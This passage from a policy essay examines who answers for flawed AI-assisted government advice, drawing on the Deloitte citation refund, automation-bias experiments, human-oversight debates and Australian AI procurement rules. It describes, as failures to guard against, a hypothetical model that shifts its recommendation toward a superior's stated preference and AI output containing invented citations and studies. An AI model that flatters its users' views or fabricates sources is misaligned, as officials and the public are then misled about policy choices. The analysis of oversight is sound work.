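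Deloitte also wrote that it had told the employment department what caused the errors. In correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), deputy secretary Tania Rishniw replied that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed citations but had never told her department that AI was the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement and to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, partly because Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

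Deloitte refunded about 22% of the price. Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, wanted a full refund. Deloitte maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. If so, the government still received most of what it had paid for. According to HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, the firm redid the citations by hand. Its covering letter for the corrected report mentions a new disclosure of the approved code-analysis tool, but no disclosure of the citation work that had probably caused the trouble.

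The partner in charge was leaving the firm by December, according to Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported that the finance department was also reviewing that month whether Deloitte should remain an approved supplier. Losing that status would have cost the firm far more than the refund. Parliament receives regular reports on breaches of the government's code of conduct for suppliers, but according to the Department of Finance, those cover consultancy contracts worth A$2 million or more, so this A$440,000 contract was too small to be included.

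Deloitte therefore bore part of the cost and taxpayers paid the remaining A$342,000 or so. The partner apparently lost their job. The released letters don't show whether anyone in the employment department tried to look up a reference before accepting the report.

Outsiders exposed the errors in both countries using only the published text, because anyone can check whether a book exists. The port memo's fault was a preference that shifted the recommendation, which outsiders could not find the same way. The memo's cables are real, its statements may all be accurate, and few people outside the department would see it, so the department would have to rely on its own officials to notice the preference.

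### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

People who over-rely on automated advice show automation bias, and people who reject it despite evidence that it is good show algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received a recommendation and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was supposedly an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was right.

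Participants switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. People seem to become more trusting with a little familiarity, then warier as they gain more. But the switching rate measures reliance rather than error, since switching was correct whenever the advice was right and the first answer was wrong.

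In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) separated the two. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier sample. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

| Result with an AI adviser | Cadets | Public |
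|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain why they followed bad advice less often. That is possible, but the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when chatbots had become common, and they were already better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, against 52% for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The training also had no visible effect on the larger problem, that both groups rejected so much good advice. Some participants may have rejected it because they were confident in their first answer.

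Research on civil servants gives less cause for alarm about automation bias but identifies a different problem. In three Dutch studies, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. In the first two studies, with 605 and 904 participants, people did not defer more to the algorithm than to the expert. In the second study, however, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's supposed source.

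The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither pattern. It took place soon after a national scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the public consequences some officials faced improved the judgement of others, at least for a while.

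*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, found that the officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and that explanations made no difference to their trust. A reviewer is least likely to challenge advice that matches their own view, as the port memo's sanctions recommendation did, and attaching the model's reasons may not help.

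Unlike the experiments above, one from 2023 used a language model that writes a full argument. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants interviews and financial data about a company and asked which of its brands it should invest in. They chose a problem that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, tended to get wrong. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those who worked without it. Current models are far better, so that figure is out of date, but this task is the closest of these to policy advice. A consultant could catch GPT-4's mistake only by going back to the interviews and financial data.

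### Whether a human signature is enough

Many governments respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its output. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green writes that most of the evidence suggests people can't reliably catch an algorithm's errors. He argues that officials who wrongly believe human review works will therefore adopt tools they should have rejected, and that the vendors and policymakers behind those tools will escape blame. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it could use the tool.

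*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) is the best reply. It examined a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when overriding a score required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family, so they could notice that a score looked odd. The desk officer, who has the 14 cables, is in a similar position, but the assistant secretary has only the memo.

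The paper also cites earlier findings that time pressure increases over-reliance on software, while expecting to have to justify oneself reduces automation bias. One would expect the second finding from Lerner and Tetlock's review. Green's general warning still holds, because one hotline can't show that human review is reliable elsewhere. But the evidence suggests that the conditions of the review matter more than whether somebody signs.

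The person who signs advice written by a model may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The pilots received much of the blame, although the autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving them to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised.

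The comparison has limits. Those pilots had minutes, whereas the desk officer had time to read the cables, chose to consult the model and wrote the prompt. It is fair to hold the officer responsible for a misread cable, unless the department had secretly instructed the model to support the administration's priorities or the vendor had changed the model overnight. Also, the nearest person does not always take the blame. The Deloitte partner left, but the firm also paid, and in the American case the White House blamed the formatting.

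A signature does at least give a reviewing body someone to question, even if that person read only the memo.

### Comparing the available rules

A useful rule should make officials more careful, correct mistakes, or both. Some rules only settle afterwards whose fault a mistake was.

| Rule | Deters carelessness | Corrects mistakes | Assigns fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the adopting official | A little | No | Yes |
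| Require that official's own written reasons | Yes, if someone will ask about them | Sometimes, before the decision | Yes |
| Disclose AI's influence | A little | Only if a reviewer follows it up | In part |
| Make vendors preserve evidence | Hardly | By making later tests possible | Yes |
| Withdraw the model | Hardly | Yes, if its replacement is better | No |

Naming a responsible official is easy, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. The American health report was closely identified with a cabinet secretary and still contained invented studies. Requiring officials to write their own reasons does more, because they may find as they write that they can't justify the case for sanctions. Officials could have a chatbot write those reasons too, but a superior can discourage this by spending ten minutes questioning them about the reasons in person.

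The Australian finance department's 2026 guidance requires its staff to disclose AI content that significantly influences decisions on policy, advice or operations, according to the trade publication IDM. Staff must also disclose AI content if a reader could mistake it for human work or if no subject expert has checked it. They needn't disclose routine drafting or summarising that they have reviewed and approved.

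The exception for routine work could exempt the cases where disclosure matters. Deloitte regarded its citation work as a publishing task, and the desk officer could just as sincerely describe the port memo as drafting that they had reviewed. A better test is whether the model supplied the recommendation or any reason for it, however carefully a person checked the text afterwards. Agencies would also have to avoid treating disclosure as an admission of laziness, or staff would stop disclosing.

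Australia's Department of Finance has also added AI clauses to its template contracts for consultants. An agency must state whether it consents to a consultant's use of AI. If it does, the consultant may use only approved systems and must check their output and keep detailed records of their use. The law firm Mallesons notes that the government's similar model clauses cover even background research. Brake reports in *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* that the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador went further after another faulty Deloitte report, and that its government may now audit how suppliers use AI.

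Rules like these would have given the employment department a clear breach to act on. But they were written for consultants, and the port inquiry also needs access to the exact version of the model the officer used. A contract could require the company that runs the model to keep that version available for two years and to run tests on it for an official inquiry. This would cost the government money and wouldn't improve the memos themselves. But without it, a department may be unable to tell whether the officer's prompt or the model was at fault.

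Australia may also impose duties on AI developers by law. In November 2026 its government proposed that developers allow independent evaluation of their most advanced models and report incidents promptly, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). A parliamentary committee wants to stop regulators from using certain compulsory reports to impose penalties, although regulators could still investigate independently. Companies report more freely when their reports can't be used against them, so the trade-off resembles the one Congress made over Iran-Contra. These proposals aren't law yet, and they concern dangerous incidents rather than poor advice.

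Withdrawing a model is the only rule in the table that directly changes the model's future advice. Withdrawal can also destroy evidence, so an agency should first secure investigators' access to the model. It helps only if the replacement is better, rather than another model that agrees with its users just as readily.

### Who should answer for the port memo

The best combination of measures for the port memo starts with the assistant secretary's own reasons, written before the decision. A few sentences would be enough if they mentioned the wish for a tougher regional policy and what would make a formal warning the better choice. The memo would also disclose the model's role. The department would keep the exchange with the model, and its contract would require the vendor to keep the model version.

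Someone also has to read these records while they can still affect the decision. The department could pick a few AI-assisted memos each month and have a senior official from another bureau question both the officer and the assistant secretary about them. Neither would know in advance which memo would be chosen or what the questioner thought of the policy. Most memos would never be chosen, but everyone who wrote one would have a reason to read the cables because theirs could be.

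After the failure, each party would be held responsible for its own part. If the officer had read the cables and disclosed how they used the model, the department should do no more than correct the officer's prompting habits, because punishing an honest disclosure would teach others to hide theirs. If the officer had claimed to have read all 14 cables but had read only three, a reprimand or worse would be fair, regardless of what the model wrote.

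The assistant secretary should have to explain to a superior, and to Congress if it asks, why they didn't ask about the alternatives before accepting a recommendation that matched their own view. The president would still decide whether to dismiss them.

The department would have to answer for the tool, because it could have run the inspector general's test, with and without a superior's stated preference, before giving the tool to its staff. It should now warn staff to leave such preferences out of their prompts, then repeat the test on the current model and on any proposed replacement. If a superior's preference sways every available model as much as this one, switching models would achieve little, and the department should stop using models to choose between options until one passes the test.

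The vendor would owe the department the preserved version and honest answers about any changes to it. It should lose money or the contract if it failed to provide them, or if it had promised that the model wouldn't defer to its users in this way. Without that promise, the department would have little to claim, and should ask for one in the next contract.
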